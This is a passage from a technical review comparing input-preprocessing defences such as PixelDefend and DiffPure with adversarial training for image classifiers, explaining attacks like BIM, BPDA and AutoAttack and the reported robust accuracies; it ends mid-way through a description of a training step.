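# Input preprocessing and adversarial training compared under the basic iterative method at small and large perturbation budgets

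## The attack, the perturbation budget and the two kinds of defence

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gives it the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than images with much larger amounts of random noise. Adversarial changes are more effective because the attacker computes them from the classifier itself.

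Researchers have tried two main ways of protecting a classifier against such pictures. They either clean each picture before it reaches the classifier or train the classifier on attacked pictures until it labels them correctly. Comparing the two requires a limit on what the attacker may change, an attack to run within that limit, and a score.

### The budget and the two accuracies

A digital colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attack may change any one of these numbers. Under a budget of 8, an attack may move a value of 100 to anywhere between 92 and 108, and may also change every other value in the image by up to 8. This measure of change is called the L-infinity norm, and it equals the largest single change, however many pixels the attack alters.

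Papers write the same budget in different units. Kurakin and colleagues count whole colour steps, so their ε is 8, as do Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) in *PixelDefend*, an early paper on cleaning images with a generative model. Most later papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write 8/255, which is about 0.0314. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write 0.031 and explain it as 8/256. Although 0.031 comes to 7.9 colour steps, the difference is too small to affect any comparison between defences, so 8, 8/255 and 0.031 can all count as one budget. It is the usual budget for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, because so small a change should not alter the true label.

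Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack at a stated budget. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) calculates it by attacking every test image, classifying the results, and dividing the number of correct labels by the number of images. An image that the classifier already got wrong normally counts as a failure. Some papers report the attack's success rate instead. For attacks that seek any wrong label, Dong and colleagues divide by only the images that were initially classified correctly. If a classifier has 80% clean accuracy and 40% robust accuracy, the attack's success rate is therefore 50%, not 60%.

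### The basic iterative method

Gradient attacks start from the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the harmful direction. Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each, and they named the result the basic iterative method, or BIM:

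X₀ = X

Xₙ₊₁ = Clip { Xₙ + α · sign(∇J(Xₙ, y)) }

X is the original image, y its true class, J the loss and α the step size. The sign function throws away the gradient's magnitude, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly α, up or down. The clipping then enforces the budget. For a single pixel value with original value x and proposed new value v, it is

Clip(v) = min { 255, x + ε, max { 0, x − ε, v } }.

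With ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 has to stay between 92 and 108. One that starts at 250 has to stay between 242 and 255, because 255 is the maximum pixel value.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1, so each iteration changes a pixel value by at most one colour step, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. Song and colleagues used the same rule and rounded down to a whole number, which gives the following iteration counts.

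| Budget ε | ε + 4 | 1.25ε | Steps run | Steps to spare after reaching the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| 32 | 36 | 40 | 36 | 4 |

The rule is a heuristic that Kurakin and colleagues chose to allow enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the allowed region, but few enough to keep the computation manageable. The last column shows how little slack it leaves. At ε = 2 a pixel value reaches the limit only if both of its steps go the same way, and at ε = 32 the attack has no more slack in absolute terms than at 16. This is a light attack by later standards. Athalye and colleagues ran between 100 and 10,000 iterations, as many as each attack needed to converge. A high iteration count does not by itself make an attack strong, since the loss often levels off after a few iterations and step size matters a good deal.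 Still, withstanding ten steps of BIM is an easier test for a defence than withstanding several hundred.

Most papers now call this iteration projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use the same signed step and projection back into the budget, but they start from a random point within the budget instead of the original image, and restart from many such points. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five test images from each of two datasets and found that the final loss values clustered closely, which suggests that one start usually does about as well as another. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, call BIM and PGD nearly identical apart from the random start and see little use in running both.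 Song and colleagues treat them as the same method.

Results for BIM and PGD can therefore be compared, provided each robust accuracy figure is reported with the attack and settings that produced it. A PGD run in a recent paper may differ from the 2016 recipe in step size, number of steps and restarts, and any of these can change robust accuracy more than the random start does.

### Where each defence acts

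Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights before deployment. During training, the developer repeatedly runs an attack such as PGD against the current network and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. This is a min-max problem in which the attacker raises the loss and the trainer lowers it. The developer must choose the attack and the budget in advance. The result is an ordinary classifier that takes images directly, and an attacker can compute its gradients in the usual way. Athalye and colleagues examined the version that Mądry and colleagues had proposed and concluded that it does not work by making gradients less useful to the attacker.

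A preprocessing defence changes the picture when the system is used, before the picture reaches the classifier. If f is the classifier and g the preprocessor, the defended system computes f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The preprocessor may be as simple as JPEG compression or a reduction in the number of colours. It may also be a generative model that moves the picture towards the classifier's training data, a defence called purification. Diffusion purification, the leading recent kind, adds Gaussian noise to the picture and then removes it with a diffusion model. The classifier can stay unchanged, so Song and colleagues could present their purifier as protection for models already in use. A developer can also put a preprocessor in front of an adversarially trained classifier.

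### Attacking the classifier alone, or the whole pipeline

With a preprocessor in place, "the gradient of the loss" is ambiguous, because the attacker can differentiate either the classifier or the whole pipeline. A toy example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose the preprocessor g rounds every pixel value to the nearest ten, with 105 rounding up to 110. One pixel has an original value of 100, and the budget is 8. The classifier on its own is right at 100 and 101, wrong at 102 and 103, right again from 104 to 107, and wrong from 108 upwards. Its loss follows the same pattern, climbing from 100 to a peak between 102 and 103, dipping, and then climbing again past 110.

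A preprocessor-blind attack works on f alone. Ten steps of BIM raise the pixel to 103, after which it hovers around the peak and finishes at 102. The bare classifier gets this wrong, but the pipeline rounds 102 to 100 and gives the right label, so an evaluator who stopped there would report that the defence had worked. Yet 105 is also within the budget, and the pipeline rounds it to 110 and gets it wrong. The attack missed this adversarial example because it did not take the preprocessor into account.

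In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) describe this as a common way of testing preprocessors, and warn that a pipeline can look robust simply because its weak points differ from those of the bare classifier. They tested a denoising network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The network had kept 75% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 in its original evaluation, but a stronger attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Carlini and colleagues go further and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They apply the standard used in cryptography, where the designer assumes that the opponent knows how the system works.

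An end-to-end attack works on f(g(x)). In the toy pipeline, moving the pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing after rounding, so the gradient through g is zero and BIM, which follows the gradient's sign, leaves the pixel unchanged. Athalye and colleagues call gradients that are missing or wrong in this way "shattered". The resulting robust accuracy would be high because the attack failed, so it would not be evidence of robustness.

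Their remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker sends the picture forward through the real preprocessor, but when computing the gradient replaces it with a differentiable stand-in. For a preprocessor whose output stays close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

∇ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x).

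On the toy pipeline, the pixel starts at 100. The attacker computes the slope of the loss at the rounded value, also 100, and steps up to 101. That still rounds to 100, where the slope is positive, so the pixel keeps moving past the peak where the blind attack got stuck. On the fifth step it reaches 105, the pipeline rounds it to 110, and the label is wrong. The forward pass has to use the real preprocessor. Using the identity in both the forward and backward passes would just repeat the blind attack, and Athalye and colleagues found that using a stand-in in both passes failed completely or did far worse. Even when BPDA works, each gradient is slightly off, so the attack often needs more iterations.

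The identity is a poor approximation of a preprocessor that changes the image substantially. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how various preprocessors respond to clean images. BPDA was effective against filters and JPEG compression, which stayed close to the identity, but much less effective against diffusion purifiers, which made larger, structured changes even to clean images. A diffusion purifier that withstands BPDA with the identity may therefore score well because the approximation is poor.

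Random preprocessors need a further tool. Suppose the toy pipeline adds a random number between −10 and 10 before it rounds. A pixel at 100 now comes out as 100 about half the time, and as 90 or 110 about a quarter of the time each. If the slope of the loss points downwards at 90 and upwards at the other two values, one gradient in four sends the attack the wrong way, and because BIM keeps only the sign, each bad draw costs a whole step. Expectation over transformation (EOT) runs the pipeline several times on the same picture, averages the gradients, and only then takes a step:

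∇ E[f(g(x))] ≈ (1/n) · (∇f(g₁(x)) + … + ∇f(gₙ(x))),

where g₁ to gₙ are separate random runs of the preprocessor. In this pipeline the attacker needs BPDA inside each run as well, since rounding is flat whatever the random number was. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised EOT for a different purpose, to make objects that fool a classifier from many angles. They printed a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

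Current papers name their attacks after these ingredients. *PurSAMERE* (2026), which proposes a new purifier, reports a "gray-box" attack of 20 PGD steps separately from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence. It labels the white-box attacks by the number of BPDA steps and the number of EOT runs per step.

### Measured robust accuracy as an upper bound

A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label for every change within the budget. A successful attack proves that the image is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is safe, because no attack checks every change. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a better attack can only lower that bound. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, point out that computing the exact value is in general intractable,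 and NP-hard for L-infinity budgets even with single-layer networks. Certified methods prove a lower bound instead, but it is often far below the true value. Uesato and colleagues stress that an estimate of ordinary test error is equally likely to be too high or too low, whereas an attack can only overestimate robustness.

AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combines four attacks with fixed settings and is intended as a standard, demanding test of robustness. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correct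 only if the network classifies it correctly under all four. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark.

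Stronger attacks lower the upper bound on robust accuracy by very different amounts for different defences. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Another model in the same evaluation fell from a reported 31.4% to zero, although the cross-entropy version of PGD alone had left its accuracy at 89.48%. Testing a defence with an attack designed by its defenders is not enough either. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with a test tailored to the defence. The upper bounds for purifiers are still changing. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, attacked a diffusion purifier with exact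 gradients at 8/255 and measured between 43% and 46% accuracy. The original evaluation, which used approximate gradients, had reported 70.64%.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same computing allowance and plots its robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. Each attack's score depends on how close this robustness curve is to the lowest curve the attacks achieve together. The scores rank attacks only against each other, and the true curve may be lower still.

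Standard attacks tend to give a looser upper bound on robust accuracy for preprocessing defences than for adversarial training. RobustBench admits only classifiers that have usable gradients, give the same answer every time and run no optimisation loop when classifying. Adversarially trained networks generally meet these conditions. Rounding does not leave usable gradients, and diffusion purification can give different answers for the same input. Croce and colleagues excluded such models because no standard attack tested them reliably. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), another purification paper, acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion-based defences and that PGD with EOT is the more effective test. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its figures can be compared with those for adversarial training.

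## The case for cleaning the input before classification

With adversarial training, the developer must guess how the attacker will behave and do a long training run for every new classifier. Advocates of preprocessing think most of this work is avoidable. They believe a defender can remove the perturbation from an attacked image without knowing the attack, its budget, or the classifier that will receive the image.

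### Discarding detail the classifier does not need

The simplest way to act on this idea is to throw information away. A pixel in an ordinary colour image can take about 16 million values, far more than anyone needs to recognise a frog. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argue that the surplus precision mainly gives attackers room to work. They propose "squeezers" that reduce it. One kind lowers the colour depth. To reduce a value v between 0 and 1 to i bits, it computes

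squeeze(v) = round((2ⁱ − 1) · v) / (2ⁱ − 1),

so that one bit leaves only black and white. Another kind, the median filter, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.

On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues ran BIM with pixel changes of up to 0.008, or about 2/255, on 100 images that their network had classified correctly. The network classified only 8% of the attacked images correctly. Reducing the attacked images to four bits per colour channel raised this to 29%, and a median filter two pixels wide raised it to 56%, though the filter also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 89.29%. The attack used the network's weights but did not account for either preprocessing step.

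Xu and colleagues use squeezers to detect attacks, by comparing the network's predictions before and after squeezing and rejecting the image if the two differ too much. They do not recommend a squeezer as a defence on its own, because an attacker who knows about it can exploit it. Against the one-bit filter, for example, the attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see a plain grey square, but the filter would turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose.

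They did, however, compare the one-bit filter with adversarial training on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The adversarially trained network came from Mądry and colleagues, who had trained it with PGD at a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255. It did better than the filter at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, but at 0.4 its accuracy fell to 14.84%, compared with 87.60% for the filter. The filter stayed accurate largely because most pixels in the digit images are close to pure black or pure white. A change of 0.4 leaves a black pixel below the rounding threshold of 0.5, so the filter restores it exactly, however much the attacker knows. Photographs lack this protection because their pixel values fall everywhere in the range, including right beside the thresholds.

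### Moving an image back towards the training data

Song and colleagues offered a more general explanation of why attacked images are misclassified. A classifier's accuracy holds only for images of the same kind as those it was trained on. They proposed that an attack, although it changes each pixel very little, moves the image into a region where the training data had almost no examples. The classifier then fails for the same reason that a network trained on handwritten digits would fail on photographs of house numbers. This would also explain why an adversarial example computed for one network often fools another, because both were trained on the same data and so lacked examples from the same regions.

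Testing the idea required a way to measure how probable an image is. Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image row by row and predicts each colour value from the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these predictions:

p(X) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

A PixelCNN model trained only on clean images gave lower scores to images attacked at a budget of 8, whichever attack was used. The drop was clearest for FGSM and BIM, and smaller for DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest change that will fool the classifier.

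In one control, random noise of up to 8 colour steps also made images improbable. Of 10,000 test images, 175 crossed a chosen threshold of improbability when clean, and 9,874 crossed it with noise added. Yet the classifier labelled 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, against 92.0% of the clean ones. An improbable image is therefore not necessarily misclassified, and low probability cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Purification can rely on the weaker assumption that making an attacked image probable again usually removes whatever misled the classifier.

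PixelDefend, their purifier, tries to find the most probable image X* near the image X that it receives:

maximise p(X*), subject to ‖X* − X‖∞ ≤ ε_defend.

The defence radius, ε_defend, limits the purifier just as ε limits the attacker. An exact search is computationally intractable, and a standard gradient-based optimiser did badly too. Song and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points on each of ten attacked images, and it mostly failed to make them more probable. They settled on a greedy procedure:

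1. Take the first colour value, x, in the top left corner.
2. Set the allowed range from max(x − ε_defend, 0) to min(x + ε_defend, 255).
3. Use PixelCNN to compute the probability of each of the 256 possible values, given the values already purified.
4. Replace x with the likeliest value in the allowed range.
5. Repeat for the next colour value until the image is finished.

Suppose an attack has raised a value from 100 to 108 and the radius is 16. PixelDefend can then replace the 108 with any value from 92 to 124. It picks 101 if the purified pixels above and to the left make that the most likely value in the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and each choice is final, so an early mistake affects every later prediction. The purified images were more probable than the attacked ones but still less probable than clean images. On one graphics processor, PixelDefend processed 3.6 images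 per second.

The radius must be large enough for the purifier to get back to the original image, but small enough that it does not change what the picture shows. With no limit, the purifier would push every input towards the same most probable image. Song and colleagues aimed for a radius that overestimated the attacker's budget while keeping clean accuracy high. On CIFAR-10 they fixed it at 16 for attacks of 2, 8 and 16, to show that the defence did not need adjusting to each one.

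Sixteen is also the largest of those budgets, so the original image always lies within the range the purifier can search. After an attack with a budget of 32, it might not. The claim that purification needs no knowledge of the budget is a little too strong, because PixelDefend needs an upper limit on the budget, though not its exact value. An adaptive version, which leaves an image unchanged if PixelCNN already assigns it a high enough probability, depends on the attacks more directly. Song and colleagues set its threshold with the possible attacks in mind and concede that it is no longer strictly attack-agnostic.

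### PixelDefend against a network trained on BIM

Song and colleagues tested PixelDefend with a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG. They compared it with a ResNet trained on BIM examples and with feature squeezing, which they implemented by reducing images to 32 colour levels and then applying a median filter. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean | BIM, ε = 2 | BIM, ε = 8 | BIM, ε = 16 |
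|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, undefended | 92 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, feature squeezing | 84 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet, trained on BIM | 87 | 74 | 32 | 6 |
| ResNet, PixelDefend | 85–88 | 71 | 46 | 25 |
| VGG, undefended | 89 | 44 | 2 | 0 |
| VGG, PixelDefend | 82 | 80 | 61 | 48 |

On the ResNet, adversarial training beats purification by three points at a budget of 2, but purification leads by 14 points at 8 and by 19 at 16. The purified VGG has the best figures at every budget, but Song and colleagues did not train a VGG on BIM examples, so there is no adversarially trained VGG to compare it with. The VGG was also harder to attack without any defence, keeping 44% accuracy at a budget of 2. The higher figure in their abstract, 70% at a budget of 8, comes from combining PixelDefend with an adversarially trained network.

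Purification also did better on Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. With a radius of 32, the purified ResNet kept 83% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 76% at 25, compared with 76% and 63% for the network trained on BIM.

A stronger adversarially trained baseline than the ResNet was available. For each training example, Song and colleagues drew a budget from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8, took its absolute value and cut it off at 16. They varied the budget to keep the network from specialising in one value, but about seven in ten training budgets fell below 8. Mądry and colleagues trained at 8 throughout and reported 47% accuracy at that budget under PGD. This is about what PixelDefend achieved on the ResNet, although the networks differed, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Much of purification's lead at a budget of 8 may therefore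 come from how the ResNet was trained.

*Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, by Bai, Feng and colleagues, reports a later rerun that raises a different doubt. It used a 50-layer ResNet, PGD at the same three budgets, and the same defence radius. Adversarial training gave 73%, 29% and 6%, almost exactly the original figures. PixelDefend gave 82%, 73% and 56%, and feature squeezing gave 81%, 51% and 34%. At a budget of 2, feature squeezing had risen from 13% to 81%, and adversarial training had lost its small lead. A likely reason is that an attack computed on the classifier alone does not target the full pipeline, so the damage it does there depends on the network and the settings.

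The main weakness of the original comparison is that the attacker had full access to the adversarially trained network but only partial access to PixelDefend. Song and colleagues gave the attacker the classifier's weights. Those weights are the whole defence for the network trained on BIM, but PixelDefend also purifies the input before classification, so the attack on it was preprocessor-blind.

Against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, the purified ResNet kept 80% and 78% accuracy at all three budgets, while the network trained on BIM fell to 25% and 8% at a budget of 16. Both attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. A tiny change is enough to fool an undefended ResNet, so the purifier had only a tiny change to remove, whatever the budget. The same attacks needed larger changes to fool the adversarially trained network, and the larger budgets allowed them.

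Song and colleagues considered an attacker who targets the purifier as well as the classifier, and gave three reasons to think such an attack would usually fail. First, when they tried running BIM through the entire chain of PixelCNN predictions, the chain was so deep that the gradient vanished and the images came out unchanged. The attempt took about ten hours for 100 images. Second, they cited the failure of their own optimiser as evidence that gradients through PixelCNN are not useful. Third, they expected few changes to fool both the purifier and the classifier, because the two models are trained separately and a direction that makes an image more probable should have little to do with the direction that changes its label.

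Only the argument about separate models concerns whether adversarial examples exist. The others concern how hard the examples are to find with one method, and a better method could overcome that difficulty. Song and colleagues promised to publish their code and invited others to attack it. Athalye and colleagues soon used BPDA to reduce PixelDefend's accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%.

### Transformations chosen because attackers cannot differentiate them

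Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, adopted as a design principle what Song and colleagues had treated as a fortunate side effect. They argued that a strong preprocessor should be both random and impossible to differentiate. They criticized adversarial training because its networks are differentiable, which lets attackers use all the standard methods.

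They studied five transformations on ImageNet. Three were simple: cropping and rescaling the image, reducing its colour depth, and JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75 out of 100. They expected the other two to work better.

Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of pixels, each with a probability of one half in the experiments, and discards the rest. It then builds a new image by minimising the mismatch at the selected pixels plus a penalty on the differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty smooths the image, which tends to erase adversarial changes because they are small and local. The attacker also cannot predict which pixels will be kept.

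Quilting replaces the whole image with patches from clean images. Guo and colleagues built a library of one million patches, each five pixels square, from clean training images. For each part of the incoming image, the method finds similar patches in the library, picks one, and joins it to its neighbours along the least visible seam. The attacker has not altered any pixel in the result, but still influences which patches the method selects.

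An ordinary network that had never seen transformed images classified 30–40% of attacked images correctly after total variance minimisation or quilting. Averaging over 30 random crops gave 40–60%, with the network's 76% accuracy on clean images as the expected upper limit. The results improved greatly when Guo and colleagues retrained the network on transformed images. This weakens one argument for preprocessing, which is that it was supposed to avoid retraining.

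They then compared the retrained networks with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on FGSM examples computed against several networks. They left out JPEG compression, which had already proved weak when the attacker had the weights of the network trained on compressed images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimisation | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
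|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 80.3 |
| FGSM | 49.5 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 69.2 |
| BIM | 43.9 | 41.0 | 33.2 | 5.1 |
| DeepFool | 44.9 | 44.7 | 34.5 | 1.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 41.1 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 22.2 |

Adversarial training did best against FGSM, the attack used in its training, and did worse than every transformation against the other three attacks. Under BIM, total variance minimisation scored 41% and quilting 33%, while adversarial training scored 5%. These figures cannot be compared with those for PixelDefend because Guo and colleagues measured the size of an attack by its average effect over the whole image, not by the largest change to any pixel. They set the attack size to 6% of the image's overall magnitude.

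The test favoured the transformations because ensemble adversarial training used only a one-step attack, and networks trained that way tend to fail against iterative attacks. A ResNet that Song and colleagues trained on FGSM examples was only 24%, 7% and 0% accurate under BIM at budgets of 2, 8 and 16. The table is therefore better evidence against one-step training than against adversarial training in general.

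The other advantage was that the attacker had the weights of each retrained network but did not know that the system would transform the image first. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this helped their defense, but noted that adversarial training, unlike their transformations, relied on prior knowledge of one of the attacks. The secrecy turned out to matter more. Accuracy fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues used attacks that accounted for the transformations.

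### Purification with a diffusion model

By 2022 purifiers had a reputation for working well only against attackers who did not account for them. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) accepted that earlier purifiers performed worse than adversarial training, but blamed the generative models they used. Some covered only part of the variety in the data, some produced poor images, and some were too predictable. Diffusion models, which had recently become the best image generators, seemed to have none of these faults. According to *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023), Nie and colleagues were the first to purify images by running a pre-trained diffusion model forwards and then in reverse, while Blau and colleagues developed a very similar idea at the same time.

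A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by training on images with varying amounts of added noise. The noise increases with time t, from a clean image at t = 0 to pure noise at t = 1. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, adds noise to the input only up to a small time t*, then uses the diffusion model to remove it.

The outward journey takes one step. DiffPure shrinks the attacked image x_a slightly and adds Gaussian noise z:

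x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z.

α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gives a standard noise schedule for diffusion models, under which α is about 0.90 at t* = 0.1. The noise then has a standard deviation of roughly 41 colour steps, five times the attacker's budget of 8 steps.

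The return journey takes many small steps. At each one, a neural network estimates the score, s, which is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. With a step of length h and a noise rate β, the update is

x ← x + ½βh · (x + 2s) + √(βh) · z,

where z is fresh noise each time. Nie and colleagues used steps of 0.001, so returning from t* = 0.1 takes 100 of them. The finished image goes to an ordinary classifier.

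Two theorems support the method. One concerns the distributions of clean and attacked images, p and q, after both have received the same amount of noise. It proves that the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, never grows as t increases:

∂/∂t KL(p_t ‖ q_t) ≤ 0.

Enough noise therefore makes attacked images statistically hard to tell from clean ones. It also drowns the content of the picture, and the other theorem describes this cost. Let x be the clean image, x̂ the purified one and δ the attacker's change. If the score stays within a fixed limit, then with high probability

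‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C₁ + γ · C₂,

where γ is half the total noise rate up to t*, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Both of the terms with γ grow with t*. Nie and colleagues conclude that there must be a best amount of noise, enough to bury the attack but not the object in the picture.

The theorems support this conclusion only loosely. The distance bound is smallest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing and the whole attack remains, so it covers only the harm that purification can do. The theoretical support for its benefit comes from the divergence result, which does not establish how much noise is enough or guarantee that the classifier will label the purified image correctly. Nie and colleagues had to find t* by experiment. As they raised it, clean accuracy fell steadily, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

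Their evaluation was much more demanding than the earlier ones because they ran AutoAttack through the whole pipeline. Storing every denoising step to compute a gradient would have taken too much memory, so they used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation in the opposite direction. To account for the randomness in the pipeline, they averaged gradients over 20 runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

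On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10, while the best adversarially trained network of the same size that used no extra training data kept 65.24%. DiffPure also had slightly higher clean accuracy, 89.02% against 87.50%. With the larger WideResNet-70-16, DiffPure kept about 71.3% against 66.6%, and it also beat a network trained on extra data, which kept 68.56%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, DiffPure led adversarial training by 3 to 8 points, depending on the network.

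DiffPure's margins were narrower than PixelDefend's, but they held against an attack that included the purifier. That attack required so much computation that the test used only 512 CIFAR-10 images, so a lead of 5.4 points amounts to about 28 images. The lead also depended on the adjoint method giving accurate gradients. Lee and Kim later computed the gradients differently and reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8% at the same budget.

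Nie and colleagues also tested DiffPure against an attack that did not account for the preprocessor. AutoAttack, run on the classifier alone, reduced its accuracy to zero. When DiffPure cleaned the same attacked images first, the classifier labeled 89.58% of them correctly, which is no worse than its accuracy on clean images passed through DiffPure.

These experiments also supported the most common claim made for purifiers, that they protect against attacks nobody planned for. The table compares DiffPure with networks that earlier researchers trained against a single type of attack. The L2 attack limits the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel, and StAdv moves pixels instead of recolouring them.

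| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1.0 | StAdv, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on L-infinity attacks | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Trained on StAdv | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| DiffPure | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

Each trained network is much weaker against attacks it wasn't trained on, while DiffPure has the best result in every column with a single setting, t* = 0.125. The best setting varied by attack, from 0.075 for L-infinity to 0.15 for StAdv, because stronger perturbations need more noise to cover them. As with PixelDefend's radius, whoever sets t* needs some idea of how large the attack might be.

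Randomness seems to account for much of DiffPure's measured robustness. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random reverse diffusion process with a deterministic equivalent, clean accuracy rose slightly, to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. They suggest that a deterministic process is easier to attack. The drop fits their view that randomness protects the classifier, but it would also fit if randomness mostly stops the attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

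Purification also shifts the extra computation of defence from training to classification. Adversarial training is done once per classifier, and the finished network runs at normal speed. With DiffPure at t* = 0.1, the time to classify one CIFAR-10 image rose from 0.055 seconds to 10.56 seconds, about 190 times as long. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that this makes DiffPure unsuitable for real-time use.

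## The case for adversarial training

Adversarial training aims to make the classifier itself give the right label everywhere within the perturbation budget. Purification leaves a fragile classifier in place and relies on a second component to keep harmful images away from it. Adversarial training produces a single network, with no rounding, denoising or random noise in front of it that could hide its gradients, so supporters conclude that standard attacks measure its robustness well.

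The evidence mostly supports the robust accuracy reported for adversarially trained networks. Dong and colleagues took a network trained on PGD examples at 8/255 and attacked it with BIM, which needs gradients, and with NATTACK, which uses only the network's output probabilities. Accuracy was 48.3% under BIM and 48.6% under NATTACK. Hidden gradients would have weakened BIM without affecting NATTACK, so a much lower figure under NATTACK would have suggested that BIM was overstating the network's robustness. RobustBench lists eleven adversarially trained networks whose developers ran another attack in addition to AutoAttack. The extra attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points.

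This does not hold for every method of training for robustness. Four networks in the same ranking, from papers that proposed other training methods, have less than 2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### The min-max objective and one training step

Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its true label, δ for the attacker's change, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The attacker looks for the change within the budget that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change (the outer minimum). If the inner maximum is small enough for some image, no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify that image, whatever method the attacker uses.

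Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, one training step went as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and their true labels.
2. Shift every colour value by a random amount of up to 8.
3. With the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values. Move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to within 8 of the original and to the range 0 to 255. Do this seven times.
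4. Compute the loss on the attacked images and its gradient with respect to the weights.
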